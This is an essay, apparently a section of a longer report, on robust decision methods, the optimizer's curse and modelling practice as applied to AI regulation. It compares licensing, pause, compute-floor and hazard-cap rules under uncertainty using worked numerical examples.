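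The next step is scenario discovery, in which a computer searches for a short description of the futures where a policy fails. Suppose the analyst samples q evenly from 0 to 0.5 and r evenly from 12 to 30. The licensing rule raises the risk in 62 percent of these futures. The description "q is above 0.2" covers 85 percent of the failures, and the rule fails in 88 percent of the futures that fit it. If the analyst adds "and r is above 15", the rule fails in 97 percent of the futures that fit, but the description covers only 78 percent of the failures. (These percentages count sampled futures and aren't probabilities.)

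Officials can use such a description to improve the policy. If licensing fails when developers are likely to move somewhere dangerous, the government could add the treaty that sends safety inspectors abroad. The risk would then stay at 9.5 percent whether or not development moves. The analyst tests the revised policy in the same futures, looks for new ones in which it fails, and repeats the process.

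An RDM study usually ends with a few trade-offs and leaves the choice to officials. With r back at 15, adding the treaty to the licensing rule raises the risk by 0.8 points if q is 0.1 and reduces it by 2 points if q is 0.5. Officials can discuss whether that trade-off is worth making without agreeing on how likely each value of q is.

### Changing course on agreed signals

With adaptive pathways, officials choose a first measure, the signals they will watch, and what they will do if each signal appears. London's flood planners, for example, monitor sea level and can bring forward or postpone a new Thames barrier.

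A licensing law could work this way too. Suppose it lapses automatically if development starts to move abroad, and that this prevents 80 percent of moves and leaves the risk at 10 percent, as if the law had never existed. The other 20 percent go ahead at a risk of 15 percent. The average risk once a move has started is then 11 percent, and the risk with the law is

8(1 − q) + 11q = 8 + 3q.

The switching value of q rises from 0.29 to 0.67, so the law lowers the risk across the whole range from 0.1 to 0.5.

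However, the law still does harm at q = 0.5 if lapsing prevents fewer than 60 percent of moves. An automatic lapse also gives developers a reason to start moving, because that would free them from the law. This could raise q, although in this example the law becomes harmful only if q exceeds 0.67.

For AI, the signal must also come early enough. In Gan's takeoff model, for example, if a test result triggered a pause only in month 17, the pause would raise the risk. A regulator could avoid this by planning a different response to late signals, such as withdrawing the newest system.

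### What counts as robust?

Analysts have several definitions of a robust policy, and they can recommend different things.

*Maximin* picks the policy with the best worst case. If q is between 0.1 and 0.5, the worst risk is 11.5 percent with the licensing rule and 10 percent without it, so maximin rejects the rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, notes that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

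*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy and the best one available in the same future. The maximum regret from adopting the rule is 1.5 points, which occurs if q turns out to be 0.5. The maximum from rejecting it is 1.3 points, if q is 0.1, so minimax regret also favors rejection, though narrowly.

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing something good enough. The analyst sets a threshold and counts the futures in which each policy meets it. If the government wants a risk of at most 9.5 percent, the licensing rule meets the threshold for q up to 0.21 and doing nothing never does, so the rule is better. If the threshold is 10 percent, doing nothing always meets it and is the better choice.

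*Info-gap* analysis, developed by Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before the policy misses the threshold. If the best estimate of q is 0.2 and the threshold is 10 percent, the licensing rule still meets the threshold with an error of up to about 0.09. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend seeking a good-enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances, which they call robust satisficing.

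McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, object that info-gap analysis tests only values near the best estimate. This makes it a poor fit for deep uncertainty, where nobody has much confidence in that estimate. An official who started from q = 0.2 might never consider q = 0.5.

McPhail and colleagues also measured how often the other criteria agree. They ranked 72 plans for southern Adelaide's water supply across 125 futures, then compared the rankings for every pair of plans. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on which plan was better in only 46 percent of pairs, about what chance would produce. The two criteria agreed in 89 to 98 percent of pairs for policies on Lake Como in Italy and a hypothetical Dutch river.

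Decision criteria are most likely to disagree when each policy is better in some futures and worse in others, which is also when the sign of the difference between them is uncertain. If one policy is at least as good as another in every future, maximin, minimax regret and satisficing all rank it at least as high. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five criteria on European energy policy and recommends that analysts use several.

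### Gan's rules under ten versions of safety research

Gan gives enough results to apply these criteria to AI regulation. In ten versions of the takeoff model, the risk without regulation is always 75 percent, but the way safety research works varies. For example, safety research may be a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive as in the main scenario, or half of what researchers learn may stop being useful for later systems. In one version, a fifth of the computing power for safety research also advances capability. In two others, danger continues after the takeoff period.

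The table shows how much each rule lowers the risk, in percentage points. A negative number means the rule raises it. The averages and regrets are calculated from Gan's results.

| Rule | Worst version | Best version | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15.3 | 70.9 | 54.1 | 5.5 |
| Pause with more safety research | 20.8 | 67.8 | 50.0 | 9.9 |
| Safety floor | 7.4 | 43.7 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
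| Pause with all computing power for customers | 6.4 | 16.7 | 11.8 | 57.1 |
| Lag on research models | −12.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 51.8 |
| Cap on monthly hazard | −24.5 | 73.7 | 21.0 | 82.5 |

Maximin picks the pause with more safety research, minimax regret picks compute floors, and someone who looked only at the best case would pick the hazard cap. The satisficing choice depends on the threshold:

- To get the risk down to 55 percent or less, the pause is best. It succeeds in all ten versions, and floors succeed in nine.
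- For a risk of 25 percent or less, floors succeed in seven versions, the pause in six and the cap in four.
- Only the cap ever gets the risk below 3 percent, and it does so in one version.

Avoiding the cap and the lag matters much more than choosing between floors and the pause. Floors and the pause both lower the risk in every version, and their results never differ by more than 10 points. With only ten versions, an analyst can also do scenario discovery by eye. The cap and the lag both raise the risk if safety research is at most half as productive as in the main scenario, or if half of its results stop being useful. The cap also raises the risk if some safety research advances capability.

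A regulator could start with floors and switch to a cap once there is evidence that safety research is productive, but would gain little from switching, because the cap beats floors in only two versions, by 1.8 and 2.8 points.

Gan adjusts each rule in each version of the model so that it delays development by at most a year, and starts each pause on its best date. A regulator who didn't know how safety research worked couldn't do this. If safety research were half as productive as the fitted value, a cap fixed in advance would raise the risk by 6.6 points instead of 20.8, but would delay development by 25 months. Floors don't have this problem, because in this model their effect on the speed of development doesn't depend on how productive safety research is.

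### Guarantees above a lower bound

A regulator could also look for a rule that stays within set limits at every plausible level of safety research productivity. Gan considers two limits together. The total hazard from three companies must stay below about 0.049 a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, but may be able to put a lower bound on it.

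Some bounds on productivity are too low for any rule to work. Without safety research, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap, even if development stood still. Researchers would need to halve it almost six times to meet the cap. At the fitted productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12, so no rule can keep both promises if productivity is below about 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value.

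Gan then describes a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The company spends 12 months on safety research alone, then repeats its original development path with an eighth of its computing power and gives the rest to safety research. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent if productivity is at 0.69 and 2 percent if it equals the fitted value. Under this policy, customers receive no service for 30 months. It remains unknown whether another policy could keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

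People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on these bounds. If the risk without regulation is 5 percent instead of 75 percent, and the regulator lowers the cap in proportion to the hazard, the bounds remain 0.57 and 0.69. This is an advantage over methods that need an agreed level of risk.

But the regulator still has to be confident about productivity, and the fitted value comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would lower the risk to about 40 percent. If the guess had been 50 percent, Gan's procedure would have given a learning rate only about 0.7 times as large. This is only a rough guide to how small the margin is, because Gan would then have refitted the hazards too. The policy also relies on early research protecting later systems. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy requires 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it would fail even if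 the fitted value were exactly right.

The cap also limits total risk less than it seems to. A hazard that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than without regulation. The chance is much lower under Gan's policy because the hazard reaches the cap only at the very end. A regulator who cares about the total risk should probably limit the cumulative hazard directly.

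### A speed limit that adapts

A company usually knows more about its technology than the regulator does, and may care less about harm to others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the rule with the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. In their model, the company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and can't scale back down. It learns about the dangers by scaling up and by waiting.

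The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows then, and forbids the company to go further. In the worst case for the regulator, the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, so no rule could do better than the regulator's own choice. If the company does know more, it may decide to stay below the limit. The company is keener on the technology than society is, so any danger that makes the company hold back is also reason enough for society to want it to hold back.

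A regulator also has no reason to abandon this limit later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under their assumptions, no other rule with the same worst-case guarantee has this property. This matters because a company might ignore a rule it expects the regulator to drop.

Setting the speed limit still requires agreed probabilities, because the regulator bases it on its own probability that the technology is harmful, and two officials with different probabilities would set different limits. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company but not the main danger in Gan's model, which is that a slower company spends more months at risk from systems it has already built. The speed-limit model also has only one company, so a limit can't drive development abroad. Someone worried mainly about those effects can't rely on the guarantee.

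### When robust choices are fragile

The advice from a robust method can also reverse after a small change in its inputs. In the licensing example, the government should reject the rule under minimax regret if q runs from 0.1 to 0.5. If the range ends at 0.45 instead, the largest regret from adopting the rule falls from 1.5 to 1.15 points, while the largest regret from rejecting it stays at 1.3, so the government should adopt the rule. The switching value for the upper end of the range is about 0.47, and it is hard to imagine evidence good enough to distinguish 0.45 from 0.5.

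With two policies and a net effect that is linear in q, minimax regret favours the rule exactly when the midpoint of the range is below 2/7. The government would get the same advice by treating every value in the range as equally likely, so the advisers' choice of range had the same effect as choosing a distribution, which they had refused to do.

Adding a future can also change the advice. Outside the ten versions, Gan also tests a case where safety research achieves nothing. Floors then raise the risk by 5.4 points, while the pause with more safety research still lowers it by 4.9. If this case were an eleventh version, the largest regret for floors would rise from 5.5 to 10.2 points, while the pause's would stay at 9.9. The minimax regret choice would switch from floors to the pause because of a case that nobody considers likely.

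Maximin favors the pause only because of two of the ten versions, in which safety research is a quarter or half as productive as in the main scenario. Without those two, floors have a better worst case than the pause. A regulator with good evidence that safety research is more productive than this could drop both versions, and maximin and minimax regret would then both recommend floors.

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can reverse the recommendation of minimax regret. With q between 0.1 and 0.45, the licensing rule has a smaller maximum regret than doing nothing. Suppose a third option is to police AI development abroad. This plan neglects companies at home, so it leaves the risk at 14 percent if q is 0.1, but at only 9 percent if q is 0.45. Its maximum regret is 5.3 points, by far the largest of the three. But because it leaves less risk than licensing when q is high, it raises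 licensing's maximum regret to 2.15 points. The maximum regret from doing nothing is still 1.3 points, so minimax regret now recommends doing nothing.

A company that opposes the licensing rule could exploit these weaknesses. It could change the minimax regret result just by persuading the analyst that q = 0.5 is possible, whereas to change an average over thousands of futures it would have to argue that high values of q are common. Analysts can limit this by publishing a switching value for each end of the range.

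### Does counting futures bring probabilities back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a general rule for choosing under deep uncertainty. In one version, the decision-maker starts with a set of probability functions (a representor) and chooses the policy whose expected result is good enough under the largest share of them. This avoids relying on a single best guess, which may lead to disaster if another reasonable guess is right. It also prevents one extreme probability function from determining the choice, as it can under maximin.

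They worry mainly about the word "share", because to say that a policy succeeds under most of the functions, someone has to measure how large different parts of the set are. If that measure is a probability, the decision-maker can average over it and get a single probability for everything, which the method was supposed to avoid.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that a measure over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is the true one. On some accounts of imprecise belief, no single probability function is correct, and the right response to poor evidence is to hold the whole set. On those accounts, the share of functions that favour a policy is more like a share of votes than a probability.

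They accept that this reply doesn't work for the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen. In the licensing example, with q between 0.1 and 0.5, the rule lowers the risk in 46 percent of futures if the analyst spaces them evenly in q, but in 58 percent if the spacing is even in log-odds. A government that went by the majority of futures would therefore reject the rule if they were spaced evenly in q and adopt it if they were spaced evenly in log-odds.

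One could also question why a policy should only have to be good enough, since a decision-maker could instead choose the policy that is *best* under the largest share of the probability functions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this alternative to an election in which each voter has one vote, and robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

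Approval voting handles similar policies better than choosing the policy that ranks first under the most functions. Suppose a combined tax and subsidy is best under 60 percent of the functions and a tax alone is best under 40 percent. If someone proposes a second version of the combined policy with a larger subsidy, each version may be best under only 30 percent, and the tax wins with 40. With approval voting, both versions would be approved under most of the functions that rank either one first, so adding the second version would not by itself make the tax win.

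This is a good reason to prefer satisficing to counting first places, but it doesn't settle where to set the threshold. In the licensing example, moving the threshold from 9.5 to 10 percent reverses the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining "good enough" by regret, so the government would need an absolute standard. It may already have one for aviation or nuclear power, but people disagree widely about how much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable.

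Experience can't settle the matter yet either. Lempert and colleagues have said researchers must test whether RDM leads to better decisions, but the effects of those decisions unfold over many decades. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them, which are much easier to observe.

### Unlisted harms and the status quo

RDM can't test a policy against a pathway that isn't in the model. If the analyst overlooks relocation, the licensing rule will look robust by any of the criteria.

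The procedure around the model may help more. Participants can add policies and futures at each round, and the search for counterexamples gives critics a formal role. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, emphasises using several models and involving the people a decision affects. If AI companies took part in a workshop, someone would probably raise relocation early. Participants are less likely to bring up a harm that none of them has an interest in raising, or that nobody has imagined.

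Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a policy that does well in every known future will also do better in unknown ones, but they aren't sure they accept it. The argument is more convincing if the policy helps by a wide margin in every known future.

Robust methods can favour the status quo, as some people worry, because a new policy can always go wrong in some future. Maximin does so in the licensing example, but mainly because the example treats the risk without the rule as known. Suppose that without the rule, competition at home might erode safety standards and raise the risk to 12 percent, and that the rule would prevent this. Doing nothing then has a worst case of 12 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the rule, so maximin recommends the rule. An analyst who allows for bad outcomes under a new policy should look just as widely for what could go wrong without it.

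In climate research, a robust method has favoured more action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each model but assigns no probabilities to the models. It then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models, which leads to faster cuts in emissions. The same approach could suit AI policy, where experts may be able to give a rough distribution for some inputs but have no idea how to weigh one theory of safety research against another.

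### Use in AI policy so far

By late 2026, RDM seems to have had little direct use in AI policy. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to the method and a study that applied it to British state support for nuclear power, so researchers in the field are at least aware of it. But most published comparisons of AI rules include only parts of an RDM study.

Gan's comparison probably comes closest, since it runs six rules through ten versions of a model. But Gan chose the versions by hand, and each changes only one feature of the main scenario. Safety research could easily be both weak and quick to lose its value, and the table doesn't show what would happen then. EleutherAI's model of AI governability samples seven inputs together, but it draws them from a single set of distributions and compares few policies.

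A fuller study could simultaneously vary the productivity of safety research, how long its results stay useful and how sharply danger rises with speed. Computing time would not be a serious obstacle, because Gan's model runs in a web browser. The reaction of foreign rivals would be harder to include, since there is no accepted formula for it. An analyst could write several incompatible formulas, in which a rival pauses in response, carries on as before or speeds up, and run every policy under each.

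## Is a fragile model better than judgement without one?

Relying on experience instead of a model leaves the policy's sign just as uncertain and makes the uncertainty harder to see. An official might still prefer experience, because even a study that tested every policy against several possible reactions from rivals would rest on guesses. But an official who supports the licensing rule because careful companies are safer is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that few companies will leave. If the risk under the displaced actor is 15 percent, "few" has to mean a q below 0.29, and colleagues can't challenge that number unless someone states it.

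An explicit model can also show opponents which assumption they disagree about. Suppose two officials both put the chance of relocation at 30 percent, but one expects a risk of 12 percent after a move and the other expects 20 percent. The rule lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points by the first official's estimate and raises it by 1.6 by the second's. Without a model, they could end up arguing about whether companies will leave, even though they already agree on how likely that is.

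*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends models partly for this reason. Its main example is a dispute over what to do with disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on one plan, and the state legislature passed it almost unanimously. This account comes from advocates of the method, though, and the agreement doesn't prove that the plan was good.

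The evidence from AI is more mixed. When workshop participants examined the Analytica model, they found that its step on the difficulty of alignment combined the question of how likely developers are to build a misaligned system with the question of how hard it is to build an aligned one. They could easily have missed this in a verbal argument. But in a separate exercise, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) still disagreed about the risk after long discussion, even though they agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI. The superforecasters seemed to distrust arguments of this kind in general, which is hard to express as a probability for any one step.

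### How a model can mislead

People may trust a number more than the guesses behind it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British modellers predicted 510,000 deaths if the government did nothing. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) points out that varying just one parameter gave a range from 410,000 to 550,000.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help. Regulators wanted a prediction covering a million years for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, so the US Department of Energy used 286 sub-models with thousands of parameters. Yet one key variable, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

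Modellers also choose which pathways to include. The US Army Corps of Engineers justified beach-protection projects with a model that, according to Saltelli and colleagues, couldn't realistically predict erosion by waves and was easy to manipulate in a project's favour. A supporter of licensing could similarly bias a model towards licensing by leaving out relocation.

Even the wording of the steps can change a headline figure. In the Analytica model, as in Bates's survey, uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's steps lowers the median risk. If the model instead listed what must go right to avoid catastrophe, the same uncertainty would raise the median.

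Sensitivity analysis should expose such problems, but many published tests are too narrow. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of the sensitivity analyses they could classify, 42 percent varied one input at a time. That is adequate if the model is linear, but they could confirm linearity for only about 7 percent of the papers. In a model with ten inputs, one-at-a-time tests stay inside a ball that fills 0.25 percent of the space of possible input combinations.

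Many modellers vary one input at a time because of their training, or because the results are easy to interpret. Some may also narrow the input ranges until the result looks better, because a client may not want to hear that a project could bring large losses as well as large gains. Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend "sensitivity auditing", which includes checking whether anyone has shrunk or inflated the uncertainty in the inputs.

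Most of these faults are reasons to audit a model rather than do without one. An official who relies on judgement can overlook relocation just as easily, and an auditor would have more trouble noticing the omission. The exception is the false authority of a precise figure, which comes from publishing the figure at all.

### The optimizer's curse

Another problem arises when an analyst compares many policies and recommends the one with the best estimated result. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this estimate tends to be too high even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest is likely to be one of those that are too high.

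In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser gives figures for options that are in fact equally good. With three options, the best-looking estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With 30, it is too high by about two. The problem is smaller if the options really differ a lot. (Smith and Winkler had to correct their own figures on this point in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because of an error in their simulation.)

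Suppose ten AI policies would each raise the risk by half a point, and a model estimates their effects with independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-looking policy will appear to lower the risk by about one point. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the ten will look helpful.

Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate of a decision's value too optimistic, but doesn't mean the decision is bad. That is reassuring if a government has to pick one of the ten policies. But a government can usually also do nothing, which has a net effect of exactly zero with no estimation error, so an inflated estimate can lead it to adopt a harmful policy.

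Unaided judgement has the same problem. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that people who informally compare projects and choose the most promising are selecting for error, but can't calculate how large it is likely to be.

### Correcting an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the analyst would expect of such a policy before seeing the model's result. In the following example, a policy's benefit is the number of points by which it lowers the risk.

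Suppose that policies of this kind have an average benefit of −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1. For this one, the model gives an estimate of +2, but its errors have a standard deviation of 3. If both distributions are normal, the corrected benefit is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. The weight on the estimate is

w = (prior SD)² / [(prior SD)² + (error SD)²] = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1,

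so the corrected benefit is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25.

A policy that seemed to lower the risk by 2 points should now be expected to raise it by a quarter of a point. The model's result still increases the probability that the policy helps from 31 to 40 percent. The corrected benefit would be positive only if the estimate were above 4.5 points or the standard deviation of the model's errors were below 2 points.

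The answer also depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Weight on the model's estimate | Corrected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 10% | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | +0.20 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 10% | +0.65 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 31% | +0.27 |

The sign changes at a prior mean of about −0.22, or at a prior standard deviation of 1.5. With a prior mean of zero, the correction shrinks the estimate but cannot reverse its sign. It can still change which policy looks best. A second policy with an estimate of +0.6 and an error standard deviation of 1 would have a corrected benefit of +0.3, more than the first policy's +0.2.

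A company that has launched hundreds of products can base its prior on how earlier forecasts turned out, but nobody has such a record for policies meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Two people could therefore accept everything in the model and still disagree about the policy. One might choose −0.5 because they think most interventions in a complicated race backfire, while the other might choose +0.5 because they think safety rules usually do a little good.

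The former GiveWell analyst concludes that the Bayesian correction is often unworkable because it assumes a prior that people don't have. On this view, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". A vague prior isn't a safe substitute either. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that some of the bias remains if the prior is wider than the true spread of values.

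The correction is therefore more useful for testing a recommendation than for producing a final answer. If the recommendation holds under every prior the people involved are willing to defend, they don't have to agree on one. If it doesn't, they at least know that they disagree about AI policies in general and not about this model.

### One long chain or many perspectives?

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed a different way to limit the influence of shaky estimates. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, takes a best guess at each and accepts the conclusion that follows. A cluster thinker weighs the conclusions of several perspectives against each other, such as a model, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. A perspective that isn't robust gets little weight, however large the effect it implies. For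 example, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

At q = 0.25, a sequence thinker would adopt the licensing rule for its benefit of 0.25 points. A cluster thinker would treat that result as weak evidence for the rule, then ask how similar rules have worked in other industries and what experienced regulators expect. If the answers were discouraging, the cluster thinker would reject the rule.

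Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that one bad number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson based a case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If the true probability of one were 1 in 100,000, the case would fail. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters usually combine several models. Expert opinion is also often a good guide to which conclusion undiscovered arguments will support, which would help when a model omits pathways.

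Correcting for the optimizer's curse can have a similar effect to Karnofsky's cap. Suppose the estimate in the first example were +20 instead of +2, with an error standard deviation of 30 instead of 3. The weight on the estimate would fall to about 0.1 percent, and the corrected benefit would be −0.48 instead of −0.25. So a more dramatic claim can deserve less influence when its uncertainty grows with it.

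Cluster thinking has serious weaknesses of its own. It is hard to check, because someone can find no fault with an argument and still give it little weight. Karnofsky acknowledges this, and he also acknowledges that favouring what seems normal can entrench bad beliefs. Perspectives may also overlap, so that three experts who rely on the same forecast look like three independent pieces of evidence.

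A strict cap can also hide a large danger. Suppose three perspectives imply that a policy lowers the risk by 0.1 points, while a fourth, equally credible, implies that it raises the risk by 5. Three of the four favour the policy, but the average of their estimates is an increase in risk of more than a point.

It is also unclear which outside comparisons to use for AI. The Analytica model lets users weigh Carlsmith's steps against several. One is the fate of species that met a more intelligent competitor, which suggests AI is dangerous. Another is the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, which suggests it isn't. Both concern the level of danger, so neither helps much in determining the sign of a licensing rule's effect. The record of industries that moved abroad to escape regulation would be more relevant.

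Karnofsky uses sequence thinking to investigate and discuss a question, but usually makes the final choice with cluster thinking. He suspects the world needs more sequence thinking, because it can lead to true conclusions that experts and common sense have missed. GiveWell found its own cost-effectiveness models more useful for clarifying its views than for ranking charities. It seems sensible to use fragile governance models in the same way, provided officials write down which other perspectives they used and how much weight they gave each.

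### Do models improve decisions?

Researchers can rarely test whether a model improved a decision, because they can't observe what would have happened without it. Holden and Ellner avoided this problem in *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (2016) by using simulated fisheries. Students chose how many fish to catch each year in an online game and tried to earn as much as possible over the whole game. Holden and Ellner then ran mathematical models on the same games with the same random events. The models started with data from each student's eight practice turns and updated their estimates after every catch.

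The salmon game simulated a population with three age groups. The table compares average profits with those of the best strategy for someone who knew exactly how the fish reproduced and grew.

| Who set the catch | Average share of that profit |
|---|---|
| Students | 64% |
| Model with the right structure but estimated parameters | 98% |
| Model that ignored the fish's ages | 72% |

The model that left out age did better than 66 percent of the students, even though its structure was wrong. But its worst results were worse than any student's, because it sometimes allowed so much fishing that the population crashed. In a simpler herring game, even a model with the right structure gave misleading results when the data were poor because the practice catches had all been similar and the environment varied a lot.

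This is good evidence that a crude model can beat inexperienced people on average, but much weaker evidence about AI governance. Almost none of the students had managed a fishery, and nobody paid them for good results. The models also had advantages that governance models lack: new data every turn, a precisely defined objective and no opponents who might react.

The pattern of failures may carry over better than the averages. A government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe cares a great deal about rare disasters, and the wrong model did worst in those cases. Holden and Ellner recommend wider use of models, but with people ready to intervene when a model recommends something risky. They didn't test that combination, which a government would probably use.

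Weather forecasting is a more impressive success, but forecasters have checked millions of predictions against the weather. Such checks are impossible under deep uncertainty, and Lempert warns that analyses based on prediction can then undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. No study seems to have compared AI policy decisions made with and without a model.

### What an honest report contains

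A report on a governance model should give the policy's net effect as well as the level of risk, and enough information for a critic to reverse the advice. For the licensing rule, with r at 15 percent and q equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the main entries could look like this:

| What to report | Entry for the licensing rule |
|---|---|
| Net effect | From 2 points lower risk to 1.5 points higher; 0.25 lower on average |
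| What would reverse the advice | An average q above 0.29, or r above 16 percent |
| Omitted harm that would cancel the benefit | 0.25 points |
| Basis for the ranges | Guesses; nobody has surveyed the companies |
| Known pathways left out | False assurance from audits, political backlash, concentration of power, faster response to emergencies |
| Conclusion | The model doesn't settle whether the rule raises or lowers the risk |

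The modellers should explain who chose each range and whether they did so before seeing the results. They should vary the uncertain inputs and their correlations together, and try at least one other model structure. They should also disclose which numbers they borrowed from other models, who paid for the work and why the payoff includes some harms and not others.

Modellers who compare several policies should list all of them, including those they dropped, along with any versions of the model they discarded. Readers can then judge how much the optimizer's curse may have inflated the estimate for the winning policy. The report should show that estimate before and after correction for the curse, under at least one pessimistic and one optimistic prior.

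Saltelli and colleagues also ask for plain-language versions of models, so that the people affected can question individual parameters. A working copy that lets an official change q and see the advice reverse would do this well. The summary needs as much care as the technical appendix, since many officials will read only the summary. "Licensing cuts AI risk by 0.25 points" would report the average accurately but would be misleading as a summary. A better summary would be "Licensing probably helps if fewer than about three in ten such rules would drive development elsewhere, but we don't know whether that is true."
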